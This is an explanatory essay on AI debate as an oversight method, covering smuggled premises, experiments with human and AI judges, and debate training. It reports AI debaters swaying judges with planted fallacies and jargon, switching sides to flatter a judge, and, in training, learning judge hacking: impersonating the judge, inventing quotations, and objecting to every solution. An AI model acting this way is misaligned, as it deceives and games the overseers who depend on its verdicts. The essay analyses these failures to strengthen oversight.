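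Ordinary people's judgements fit the evidence-based account reasonably well. Hahn and colleagues gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University short dialogues on topics such as privatising public transport. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced one of the speakers should now be. Arguments from reliable sources averaged 5.58, and those from unreliable sources, such as passers-by interviewed on television, averaged 3.21. The difference between arguments for positive conclusions, which averaged 4.53, and those for negative conclusions, which averaged 4.27, was much smaller.

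In a second experiment, 72 students judged conclusions drawn from records such as a library catalogue and a train timetable. Some arguments had the same form as the one about ghosts, in which something must be present because the record doesn't list it as absent. Their average rating was 3.36 overall but 6.16 for the library catalogue. The participants judged how convinced someone ought to be, so the experiments don't show how far the arguments changed their own beliefs.

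### How to score a judge

Suppose Bob argues that the hospital's triage software works because an audit found no failures. This is an argument from ignorance. Suppose also that the judge starts out thinking it equally likely that the software works or is failing, and that a thorough audit would detect failing software 90% of the time and wrongly report failures in working software 5% of the time. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the software works:

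(0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5) = 90%

The top line is the chance that the software works and the audit reports no failures. The rest adds the chance that the software is failing and the audit misses it. If a hurried audit detected failing software only 10% of the time, the 0.10 would become 0.90 and the answer would be 51%.

| Judge's belief that the software works | After a thorough audit | After a hurried audit |
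|---|---|---|
| Starts at 50% | 90% | 51% |
| Starts at 10% | 51% | 10% |

If an experimenter labelled Bob's argument a fallacy and marked down every judge who believed it, the scoring would be wrong for the thorough audit. A judge who went from 50% to 90% would have responded perfectly, and one who stayed at 50% would have ignored good evidence. With the hurried audit, staying at 50% would be the perfect response and going to 90% would be the mistake.

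Bob's argument can still smuggle in the premise that the audit would have found any failures. If he says only that "the audit found nothing", the judge has to guess how thorough it was. A judge who assumes that a hurried audit was thorough has accepted a false premise that Bob never stated. The experimenter should therefore ask what the judge believed about the audit as well as about the software.

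The second row of the table shows why a judge's final opinion is a poor measure of whether the judge has overreacted. Two judges who start at 50% and 10% end up far apart after the thorough audit, although both have weighed it correctly. For both, the audit multiplies the odds that the software works by 9.5, because a report of no failures is 9.5 times as likely when the software works as when it is failing. An experimenter therefore has to measure the judge's belief before and after the argument.

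Critics object that people rarely have such exact numbers. Hahn and Oaksford reply that rough numbers are often enough, and that people can check how much the answer depends on them. If the thorough audit would catch between 80% and 95% of failing software, a judge who starts at 50% should end up between 83% and 95%. This range is enough to identify a judge who ignored the audit, but not to fault one who settled on 85%.

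Begging the question is easier to score. If Alice says the software is failing because it is a failing system, she has assumed what she set out to prove. *Measuring university students' ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies* points out that circular arguments are hard to recognise because they are logically valid. Hahn and Oaksford argue that they fail because restating a premise gives the listener no reason to change their mind. A judge who was 10% or 50% sure before Alice's remark should be just as sure after it.

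A speaker's confidence can be evidence, however. If a neutral engineer kept insisting that the software was failing, the judge might reasonably suspect that she knew something. But if the organisers had assigned Alice her side, she would call the software failing whether or not it was, so her saying so should not change the judge's odds.

The same arithmetic limits how much Bob's opponent should gain by exposing his premise. *Capturing Argument in Agent-Based Models* distinguishes two ways to attack an argument. Undercutting removes the support a premise gave the conclusion, which returns the listener to their original belief. Rebutting gives evidence against the conclusion and pushes belief below that starting point. If Alice shows that the audit was hurried, she undercuts Bob's argument, and a judge who began at 50% should return to about 51%. A judge who now concludes that the software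 must be failing is mistaken, despite having detected the smuggled premise.

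## Experiments with human judges of AI debates

Experiments on AI debate usually measure how often judges pick the right answer, not how far an argument moved their beliefs. That measure can't show whether a hidden premise misled anyone. To find out, researchers have to insert the flaw into an argument themselves and see how it affects the verdicts. Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University did this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, published in October 2026.

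### Detective debates with planted tricks

The researchers used four short mysteries with known solutions, about a missing quarterback, necklace, briefcase and school trophy. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the mystery had thought guilty. Each debater spoke three times, first describing the facts, then making its accusation, then answering the other side. Judges read only the debate and did not see the original story.

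The researchers then had an AI model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal using one of four strategies:

- **Anchoring.** The debater picks one early fact and measures everything else against it.
- **Jargon.** The debater describes ordinary evidence in legal or technical language.
- **Length.** The debater adds a second reason, with facts to support it.
- **Fallacies.** The debater relies on one of seven fallacies, including false dilemma and begging the question.

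Some of the fallacies are close to smuggled premises. The instructions illustrate a false dilemma with a courtroom argument that a witness who reported seeing the defendant was either right in every detail or had made the whole thing up, when the witness might have made an honest mistake. For begging the question, they describe building the conclusion into "a loaded description", such as calling an explanation dishonest in order to prove that the speaker meant to mislead. The word "failing" has the same effect when Alice argues that the hospital should replace "its failing software".

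The researchers used 68 debates, 4 without any trick and 64 with one. The honest side used the trick in half of the 64 and the dishonest side in the other half, so the researchers could separate the effect of a trick from the effect of being right. They tested each debate that had a trick on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge switched to the side using the trick and none switched away from it. Otherwise, they generated the debate again. The results therefore apply to tricks that had already worked on an AI judge, and an average attempt would probably sway judges less.

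Four hundred people each judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus if they named the culprit. The researchers excluded 31 who failed a simple question about the story or read implausibly fast, which left 369.

### A shift of 8.6 percentage points

The debater called Side A always spoke first. Its share of the verdicts depended on who used a trick:

| Who used a trick | Judges | Chose Side A |
|---|---|---|
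| Nobody | 72 | 70.8% |
| Side A | 148 | 66.9% |
| Side B | 149 | 49.7% |

Side A's win rate was 17.2 percentage points higher when it used the trick than when its opponent did. Liu and colleagues report half of this difference, 8.6 points, as the average shift towards the side using a trick. The 95% confidence interval for this shift is 2.9 to 14.2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

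The first row of the table makes the result harder to interpret. Side A did no better with a trick than without one, but it did 21 points worse when Side B used one. Only 72 people judged the debates without tricks, so the 70.8% could easily be ten points too high or too low, and the imbalance may be due to chance. The statistical model behind the 8.6 points assumes that a trick helps either side equally.

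The evidence on fallacies alone is much weaker. The estimated shift was 7.1 points, with an interval from −3.9 to 18.0, so fallacies might have helped the debater who used them a lot, made no difference or done slight harm. The estimates for jargon (7.2 points), anchoring (9.2) and length (11.1) were also too uncertain to establish an effect for any of them individually. Only 76 people judged a debate with a planted fallacy, about 11 for each of the seven kinds, which is far too few to draw conclusions about false dilemmas in particular.

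The length strategy had the largest estimated effect, but this result is the least troubling because debaters using the strategy gave an extra reason and extra facts. A judge who found that more convincing may have been responding sensibly to more evidence, so some of the pooled shift could be good judgement.

Judges were right in 37 of the 72 debates without tricks and in 153 of the 297 with them. Both rates are about 51%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Overall accuracy stayed the same because the tricks helped honest debaters as often as dishonest ones.

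### Nobody pointed out the fallacy

When the researchers rewrote one side's speeches, they left the other side's unchanged. The opponent's rebuttal answered a fixed summary of the accusation, not the words the judge had just read. If one debater presented a false dilemma, the other never mentioned the missing option.

The opponent in this experiment could neither notice the trick nor object to it, so the first two of the four conditions for catching a flaw could not be met. The experiment tests whether judges detect a flaw without help. That was a sensible way to isolate the effect of each trick, but debate relies on the opponent to point flaws out.

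Liu and colleagues write that presentation can influence judgements "even when an opposing side has the opportunity to respond". That overstates their result, because the opposing side responded to the accusation but had no chance to respond to the trick. If it had, judges might have done much better, or they might have disregarded the objection, as mock jurors in the 1990 experiment did when a lawyer objected to a damaging question about an expert witness.

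The researchers could settle this with little extra work, since they already have 16 debates with a planted fallacy. They could rewrite the opponent's rebuttal in each to explain what is wrong with the fallacious argument, then compare the new verdicts with the original ones. Until someone does this, the study mainly shows what can happen when both debaters overlook a flaw or neither gains by mentioning it.

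### Noticing a trick and resisting it

After giving their verdicts, the judges answered questions about bias in the debate. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 55% said they had noticed bias, compared with 49% of those who had read an unmanipulated one. A judge's general sense of bias was therefore almost useless for detecting manipulation.

Judges did worse on more specific questions. Only 30% correctly named the side that had used a trick, and 11% also identified the kind. For fallacies, the figures were 24% and 8%. The 8% figure may be unfairly low, because the questionnaire described fallacies as using "one selected reasoning shortcut as a recurring reasoning pattern". A judge who had spotted a false dilemma might not have recognised it from that description.

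Judges who correctly named the side using the trick chose that side's answer 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Noticing a trick may help people resist it, but this is only a correlation. The judges answered these questions after giving their verdicts, so voting against a debater could have made them more likely to call that debater biased.

Noticing a trick didn't make judges more accurate. Those who correctly identified which side had used one chose the right answer 52% of the time, and the rest did so 51% of the time. Half of the debaters who used tricks were defending the truth, so a judge who rejected an answer because of a trick would often reject a correct one. Judges need to discount the bad argument and still weigh the good ones.

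Judges with relevant experience did not clearly do better. People who said they knew the kind of bias in their debate followed it as often as anyone else, and people very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who were not. The most confident judges were right less than half the time.

Some of the judges' written explanations show how a judge's approach can decide the verdict. In the necklace mystery, the thief's high heels left marks in a carpet, while the innocent colonel wore a suit with large pockets. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases. Those who asked who had the best opportunity were right in only 2 of 13, and many of them pointed to the pockets. Both the pockets and the heel marks were real facts in the story, but judges who started by asking who could have hidden the necklace were likely to accuse the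 wrong person. Relying on physical evidence didn't always help, though. In the quarterback mystery, judges who cited it did slightly worse than the others.

### Who speaks first

Speaking order seemed to matter more than any of the tricks. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In debates without tricks, the gap was wider, at 75% and 32%.

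These figures may partly reflect differences between the stories. The honest debater always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace debates and always second in the other two, so comparing speaking orders also means comparing different stories. The briefcase and trophy mysteries don't look harder in themselves. Among readers of the full stories who voted on the culprit, 66% and 88% said "guilty", compared with 58% and 82% for the necklace and the quarterback. But the judges read debates instead of stories, and the honest side's case may have been weaker in some debates than in others. Only a study that swaps the order within each story could separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of the story.

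The first speaker's advantage, if real, may come from setting the terms. The opening speeches in these debates contained only true facts, but each emphasised those that suited the debater's side. Barnes and colleagues saw debaters take control of the framework in their physics debates and had both sides write their openings simultaneously to prevent it.

### When the judge rejects a true premise

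Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also had both debaters write at the same time and produced each debate in both orders. They studied the beliefs judges bring with them. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about ten technologies and scientific discoveries that most people know little about.

One of the topics was supersonic aircraft. Participants first said whether they thought anyone had developed aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s:

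- The United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained the existing market.
- The United States paid for research into supersonic passenger travel, then gave up because it concluded that the idea was not viable.

The researchers counted the first statement as correct. It presupposes that supersonic passenger aircraft existed, so someone who believes nobody ever built one will reject it without thinking about American policy.

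In the debate, the honest side stated this premise openly and supported it with the example of Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner. Its opponent replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Bob would make the same kind of objection to a question about software failures that never happened, but here the dishonest debater made it against a true premise. The two objections have the same form, so the judge needs some knowledge of Concorde, or of the software, to tell which one is valid.

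The honest side also had a weakness that its opponent missed in the opening round. The honest side dated the American ban to 1973 and the start of Concorde's commercial service to 1976, three years later, so the "existing market" in the correct answer is itself a contested premise. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and acknowledge that no subject experts checked them.

Debate improved people's answers overall. Of the 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate, 41.3% were right the first time and 57.6% the second. Nineteen corrected a wrong answer, and four changed a right answer to a wrong one. Among 80 people who questioned a single AI consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 corrections and 18 new mistakes. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

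The gain from debate was statistically significant. But the debate group started well below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. The nine-point gap between the final scores could also easily arise by chance in groups this small. The study therefore gives better evidence that debate helps than that it works better than consultancy.

People who started with the wrong general belief seemed to gain most, though neither change in this table was statistically significant on its own:

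| General belief at the start | People | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Mistaken | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |

The second group's accuracy more than doubled, but most of its members still chose the wrong answer. The disputed premise was also unusually prominent in these debates, because the researchers told each debater to argue consistently with the general belief behind its answer. Judges would presumably find it harder to reconsider a premise that neither debater mentioned.

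A debate that changes someone's mind about supersonic aircraft should also help them answer other questions about the topic. To test this, the researchers asked 89 people a different question after the debate, such as whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the original questions and 58.4% on the new ones, but the second figure was not significantly better than guessing. People may have learned which statement to choose without revising the belief that had misled them.

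### Panels and votes

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. A little probability shows when they should. If three judges each have a chance *p* of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that a majority is right is:

3*p*² − 2*p*³

Majority voting strengthens whatever tendency the judges already have. If three judges vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 65% of the time, but this falls to about 35% if each judge is right only 40% of the time.

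The researchers formed 72 groups of three from people who had separately read the same debate. The majority vote was right in 31 groups (43.1%) before the debate and 45 (62.5%) afterwards. Giving confident judges more weight raised each count by only two, to 33 (45.8%) and 47 (65.3%). The improvement from before to after the debate was significant with both methods.

After the debate, groups in which most members had the wrong general belief still voted correctly only 41.7% of the time. Voting cancels out mistakes only when judges make different ones. If a phrase like "its failing software" misleads all three judges, voting does not correct the error.

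Discussion didn't help either. In another experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it online in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose by about five points. People who deliberated with two AI models improved from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

More confident judges were still more often right. Among people who had just read a debate, those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. This is the opposite of the result in the detective debates. The difference may come from the subject matter, since people can have good reason to be confident about Concorde if they have heard of it, but nobody has independent knowledge of a fictional necklace.

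### Judges with opposed beliefs

People may hold much stronger views about a public controversy than about a little-known technology. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debates about COVID-19 on 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. These judges could question the debaters between rounds. They completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies in all:

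| Judges | Debate: right before and after | Consultancy: right before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, then 71.1% | 63.4%, then 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, then 69.0% | 59.3%, then 64.3% |
| All | 63.2%, then 70.1% | 61.4%, then 60.0% |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues say that debate benefited mainstream judges most, but it raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The gap between debate and consultancy was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy hurt their accuracy more.

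Mainstream judges who started with the right answer kept it only 39.5% of the time when a consultant argued for a wrong one. Over all sessions, mainstream judges abandoned a right answer in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Having an opponent thus helped judges keep right answers, which is some of the best evidence for debate with human judges.

Debate also left judges with more realistic confidence than consultancy did. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the truth, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, where lower is better. Answering "50%" to every question would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

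The 68 participants judged several claims each, so the 896 sessions provide less information than sessions with 896 different people would. The study is also less relevant to hidden premises than Carro's. Sceptics began almost as accurate as mainstream judges, which suggests that their answers on specific claims seldom depended on their general outlook. Someone can believe that masks work, for instance, and still misjudge whether cloth masks filter as well as surgical ones. The claims in Carro's study, by contrast, were written so that a mistaken general belief would lead people to the wrong answer.

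### Judges who know what the AI thinks

A judge may also start out believing that the AI is usually right. *Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, tested how hard it is for people to catch an AI's mistakes when they already know its answer. In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could talk to an AI model that they knew was usually, but not always, right. Half first read an argument for each of the two possible answers, much like a debate without rebuttals.

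Reading the opposing arguments made people defer less to the model. Talking to the model multiplied the odds that people gave its answer by about five on average if they had not read the arguments, and by about three if they had read both sides. In an unplanned analysis, people who had read both arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong. But the improvement in overall accuracy, from 69% to 73%, was not significant, and accepting the model's answer every time would have scored 75%.

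In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw the AI's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question checking it online. Half also received an AI-written list of things to look up, but it didn't improve their accuracy. After their research, people were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. The same was true in a second wave that offered $15 for each right answer.

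Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. If so, fact-checking can make a misleading framework more convincing. Alice's argument about the melting ice cube contained three true claims and a false conclusion. A judge who spent 20 minutes looking up the claims would confirm that trapped air escapes and that ice shrinks as it melts, and might become more confident that the water level falls.

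The second study had no opponent to argue that those facts were irrelevant, so it can't show whether debate would change the pattern. Suppose a judge learns that the hospital's own AI adviser recommended replacing the triage software. When Bob questions whether the software is failing, he has to overcome the judge's trust in the adviser as well as Alice's wording. Organisers can hide the recommendation until the judge has decided, but the researchers warn that a judge may guess which answer a powerful AI favours even if nobody reveals it.

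## AI judges and what training rewards

Training a model by debate requires more verdicts than people can reasonably give, so developers would usually have a weaker AI model judge most of the debates. This judge can stop a smuggled premise only if it detects the premise on its own or accepts Bob's objection to it.

### Do AI models challenge false presuppositions?

Sieker and colleagues asked three AI models 1,104 questions in German, three times each. Every question falsely presupposed that a politician had done something at a rival party's conference. One was about the applause after Lars Klingbeil, a Social Democrat, spoke to the Christian Democrats, though he had given no such speech. The questions introduced these claims with 23 triggers of seven types, including possessives, "when" clauses and verbs such as "stop" and "regret". A model passed only if it rejected the false claim.

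In a companion study, *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, the same three linguists, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), used 882 loaded questions about what German parties stand for. For instance, they asked whether voters had discovered that the Christian Democrats want to replace the euro with a German currency, though the party doesn't want this.

| Share of answers that rejected the false claim | Conference questions | Party-position questions |
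|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 38.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.6% | 20.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.4% | 10.4% |

Plausibility probably explains much of GPT-4o's drop between the two studies. Sieker and colleagues chose claims that people would reject at once, but GPT-4o rejected 94% of the unlikely ones, such as a politician singing karaoke, and only 74% of the likely ones, such as a politician giving a speech. The type of trigger had no such consistent effect. A debater who wants to smuggle in a premise will pick a plausible one, such as that a hospital's software is failing.

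Ignorance explains only some of the failures. Lachenmaier and colleagues also asked directly about each party position six times. Even when GPT-4o got all six answers right, it rejected the false claim on all three attempts for only 53% of the loaded questions. The researchers suggest that models imitate people's reluctance to contradict each other.

All three models came out in April or May 2024, and two were small even then. Newer models have overtaken them, so the rejection rates in the table aren't usable estimates for an AI judge today. The method is still useful because it measures a model's knowledge separately from its tendency to reject questions that contradict that knowledge.

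Newer models can still defer to a false claim if it seems to come from a good source. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions with a note that credited a wrong answer to "the verified source". In seven of the eight, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, the note overturned 45% to 88% of otherwise correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was unaffected. Most of the models were less affected when the same wrong answer came from a user who claimed to be an expert.

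The notes stated the wrong answer openly, so this was not a test of presuppositions. But the result suggests that AI judges may be more easily misled by the word "failing" when it is in the organisers' question than when Alice, whom they know to be partisan, uses it.

### How AI judges respond to a debate

Carro and colleagues also showed AI judges the debates they had shown to people, which were about supersonic aircraft and other technologies. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters.

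| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so debate had little to add. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they hold. A judge in the hospital debate would lack information about the software, but might also have picked up a belief from the question.

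To study mistaken beliefs, the researchers told some AI judges to hold one, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then rose from 3.5% before the debate to 20.2% after it. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, although it was the judge that debate had clearly helped when it had no assigned belief. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told judges to answer from the assigned point of view but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. A judge that kept the false belief may just have been following the first part.

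Those questions all had right answers, but *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used 145 questions without right answers, mostly moral dilemmas. When the debaters spoke in turn, the AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, favoured the second speaker by more than chance would explain in five of the six pairings of models. The second speaker could answer everything the first had said, but the first couldn't answer the second's last speech. In the detective debates with human judges, the first speaker seemed to have the advantage, so organisers can't correct for speaking order without testing the judge they intend to use. Having both debaters write at the same time avoids the problem.

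The judge also tended to choose the same side of a dilemma no matter who argued for it. In repeated debates on the same question, about 85% of its verdicts agreed. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's existing opinions largely decided the outcome, though some positions may be easier to defend.

Debaters also adapted to what they thought the judge believed. Before some debates, the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the debater's own opinion, then let the debater choose a side. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, and rarely did so without such a description. They switched sides this way before any training on verdicts. A debater that behaves this way has little reason to question a premise the judge already accepts.

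### Why a small bias grows in training

Suppose that calling the software "failing" wins Alice 58 of every 100 debates that would otherwise be even. Tricks planted in the detective debates had about this much effect on human judges. The framing would change about 8 verdicts in 100, which is a modest risk for someone who consults a debate once. Training adds to the risk because it also changes how often Alice uses the framing.

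In a simple model of training, each round changes the odds that Alice uses the framing according to how well it pays:

new odds = old odds × (win rate with the framing ÷ win rate without it)

Here the ratio is 58 ÷ 50, or 1.16. Suppose Alice starts by using the framing in 1% of her debates, and that in round 20 Bob may or may not learn a reply:

| Rounds of training | Bob never learns a reply | Bob's reply makes the debate even again | Bob's reply wins him 58 debates in 100 |
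|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 20 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 30 | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| 40 | 79% | 16% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 94% | 16% | 0.1% |

Real training algorithms are more complicated, and the number of rounds depends on their settings. But any method that rewards winning will favour a framing that wins more often than the alternatives. If Bob never finds a reply, a framing that swings 8 verdicts in 100 will end up in almost every debate.

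If Bob's reply only cancels the effect of Alice's framing, as an equally strong counter-frame would, Alice has no reason to use the framing more or less often. She will learn to drop it only if it makes her lose debates she would otherwise win. Judges therefore need to count an exposed premise against the debater who relied on it, as Irving and colleagues proposed for misleading behaviour in general. The penalty has to be modest, since Alice's answer may still be right.

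Bob also has to learn his reply from the same judge's decisions. He will learn to say that nobody has shown the software to be failing only if he tries it at some point and wins more often when he does. If the judge treats this as quibbling, training will teach him to stop saying it.

A framing can also spread from one subject to another. Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained models on mathematics problems and found that the models learned to win over an AI judge on new problems more easily than they learned to solve them. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A model that learns to call hospital software "failing" could similarly learn to describe a school or a treaty that way.

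### Training with and without an opponent

Brown-Cohen and Kenton's August 2026 experiments provide the best evidence so far that an opponent makes such exploitation harder. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to play both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. For comparison, the researchers also trained Alice without Bob, using the same judge.

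Without Bob, Alice learned judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of being right. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or an opponent. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

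With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The researchers measured reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge who always tells right answers from wrong ones and 0 for one whose approval is unrelated to correctness. A plain accuracy score could be high even for a judge who approved everything, if most answers were right.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
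|---|---|
| Alice alone, with the AI judge | 72.6% |
| Alice and Bob, with the AI judge | 74.7% |
| Alice alone, scored against the correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between training with the AI judge alone and training with the correct answers. The gain of two percentage points is small, and the researchers say their statistics overstate its certainty because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Keeping accuracy near its peak matters more, because developers who lack correct answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

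Some of the learned behaviour bears directly on hidden premises. When Alice trained alone, one of her tricks was to declare a problem flawed, and the judge often rewarded her for it even though her answer was wrong. In debates, one of Bob's two main strategies was to object to ambiguities in a problem's wording, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. This occasionally won him a few of the eight verdicts, but rarely a majority.

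The judge was probably right to resist Bob's quibbles, since mathematics problems rarely contain contested premises. But a judge that learns to dismiss complaints about wording could also dismiss a good one, and training on mathematics gives Bob almost no practice at making good ones. The experiment shows that an opponent can protect a judge from some kinds of exploitation, but it doesn't test whether this extends to smuggled premises. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that on subjective questions, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

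Telling Bob to object only when he has good grounds is unlikely to help. The researchers' usual instructions called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded, because attacking brought him more reward. Preliminary runs that allowed draws did no better than training Alice alone, which is some evidence against declaring a draw when a question rests on a mistake.

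### What a word limit costs

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. The judge preferred longer critiques, so Bob could win whether or not Alice was right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton stopped this by reducing his reward for every word over a limit of 50, 100 or 150, but they set no such limit on Alice's solutions. They believe judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

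All three limits produced similar peak accuracy, so shorter critiques seem to have cost little in mathematics, where Bob can often point to a single wrong line. A smuggled premise takes longer to expose. He has to state something Alice left unstated, show that it is open to dispute and explain why the verdict depends on it. In the hospital debate, he might write:

| Bob's task | What he writes | Words |
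|---|---|---|
| State the premise | Alice says the hospital should replace "its failing triage software". She takes it for granted that the software is failing, and has offered no evidence. | 25 |
| Show that it is contested | The error log lists 14 wrong rankings in the two weeks after the March update, and only two in the ten weeks since. The supplier fixed the fault, and the senior triage nurse says the rankings are now reliable. | 39 |
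| Explain why it matters | All of Alice's arguments are about how soon new software could arrive. If the present software works, an early delivery date is no reason to replace it, and staff who misread an unfamiliar screen could harm patients. | 37 |

Bob needs 101 words to answer one word of Alice's. Under the 150-word limit, that leaves him only 49 to say that the hospital could repair the software and that delay isn't the only risk. With a 50-word limit, he could state the premise but not give the evidence against it. He would be making a bare objection, which did little good when lawyers tried it on mock jurors.

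This case is also easy because the error log is enough to resolve the dispute. If Alice had used a misleading framework, as she did in her argument about the melting ice, Bob would also have to explain a rival approach. His explanation gets even longer if he must use simple words and short sentences for a weak judge.

The instructions also tell Bob to find the one error that changes the outcome and leave out everything else. This keeps critiques focused, but it would force him to choose among the three premises in the hospital question. The judge rules only on whether Alice's final answer is correct, so even if Bob proves that her argument rests on an unsupported premise, the judge still has to work out whether the hospital should replace the software.

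Organisers could give Bob extra words for objections to premises, but he would learn to present every complaint as an objection to a premise. They could instead spread the same number of words over more rounds. Bob could then state the premise first and produce the error log only if Alice disputed it, which would save words whenever she conceded the point.

Some evidence suggests that extra rounds help. When Brown-Cohen and Kenton weakened their judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered, Bob began inventing quotations and claiming that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and raised her accuracy almost to its level with the stronger judge. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026), extra rounds also reduced judge hacking. But neither experiment involved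 contested premises.

### Critics that object to everything

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result from a similar design in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics. With a weak judge, the critic learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in emotional language. In the longer debates, it first said that the solution seemed right, then attacked it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer answer. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic also misled a stronger judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

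The critic often objected that a solution was "incomplete" or fell short of a full proof. Bob makes the same kind of complaint when he says Alice has left a premise unstated. Every argument leaves something unstated, so a critic rewarded only for rejections can always make this complaint. A weak judge may be unable to tell when it matters. Training against such critics could also lead judges' designers to discount complaints about missing steps, including valid ones.

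Wells and colleagues blame their rules, which always rewarded the critic for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong and always gave the critic the last word. They suggest penalising a critic if the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would keep working or whether subtler failures would replace the old ones.

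The proposer's accuracy kept rising even as the judge became less reliable. An argument by Elasky and colleagues may help explain why. Accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. Critics that object too much therefore harm the proposer's training less than judges that accept too much. But the verdicts would be of little use for checking whether a particular answer was right.

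The two training experiments differ in several ways that could explain why the judge stayed reliable in only one of them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton limited how much the critic could write, used harder problems and more capable models, and did not let Bob speak twice during training. Wells and colleagues' main comparison also came from a single set of training runs, though they saw similar behaviour in other runs.

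Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs to learn. Gould and colleagues had models write many candidate answers and kept the one that did best with the judge, which imitates some effects of training. Doing this for the critic as well as the proposer made no measurable difference. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that an untrained critic gave no advantage over training the proposer alone. Training the critic seems safer for catching smuggled premises, because an untrained critic can't develop a reply to a framing that the proposer invents during training.

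### Judges who make systematic errors

The mathematical case for debate originally assumed a judge who never makes a mistake. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes instead that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

That sounds harmless, but the fraction describes questions drawn at random, and debaters don't choose at random. Suppose a judge is wrong on 1% of questions and Alice can steer the debate towards any one of 200. If the judge's errors are scattered independently, the chance that at least one of the 200 questions will fool the judge is:

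1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%

Alice doesn't need to know in advance which question the judge will get wrong, because training rewards her whenever she finds it. So a judge who is 99% accurate on average can still be wrong in most of the debates that matter.

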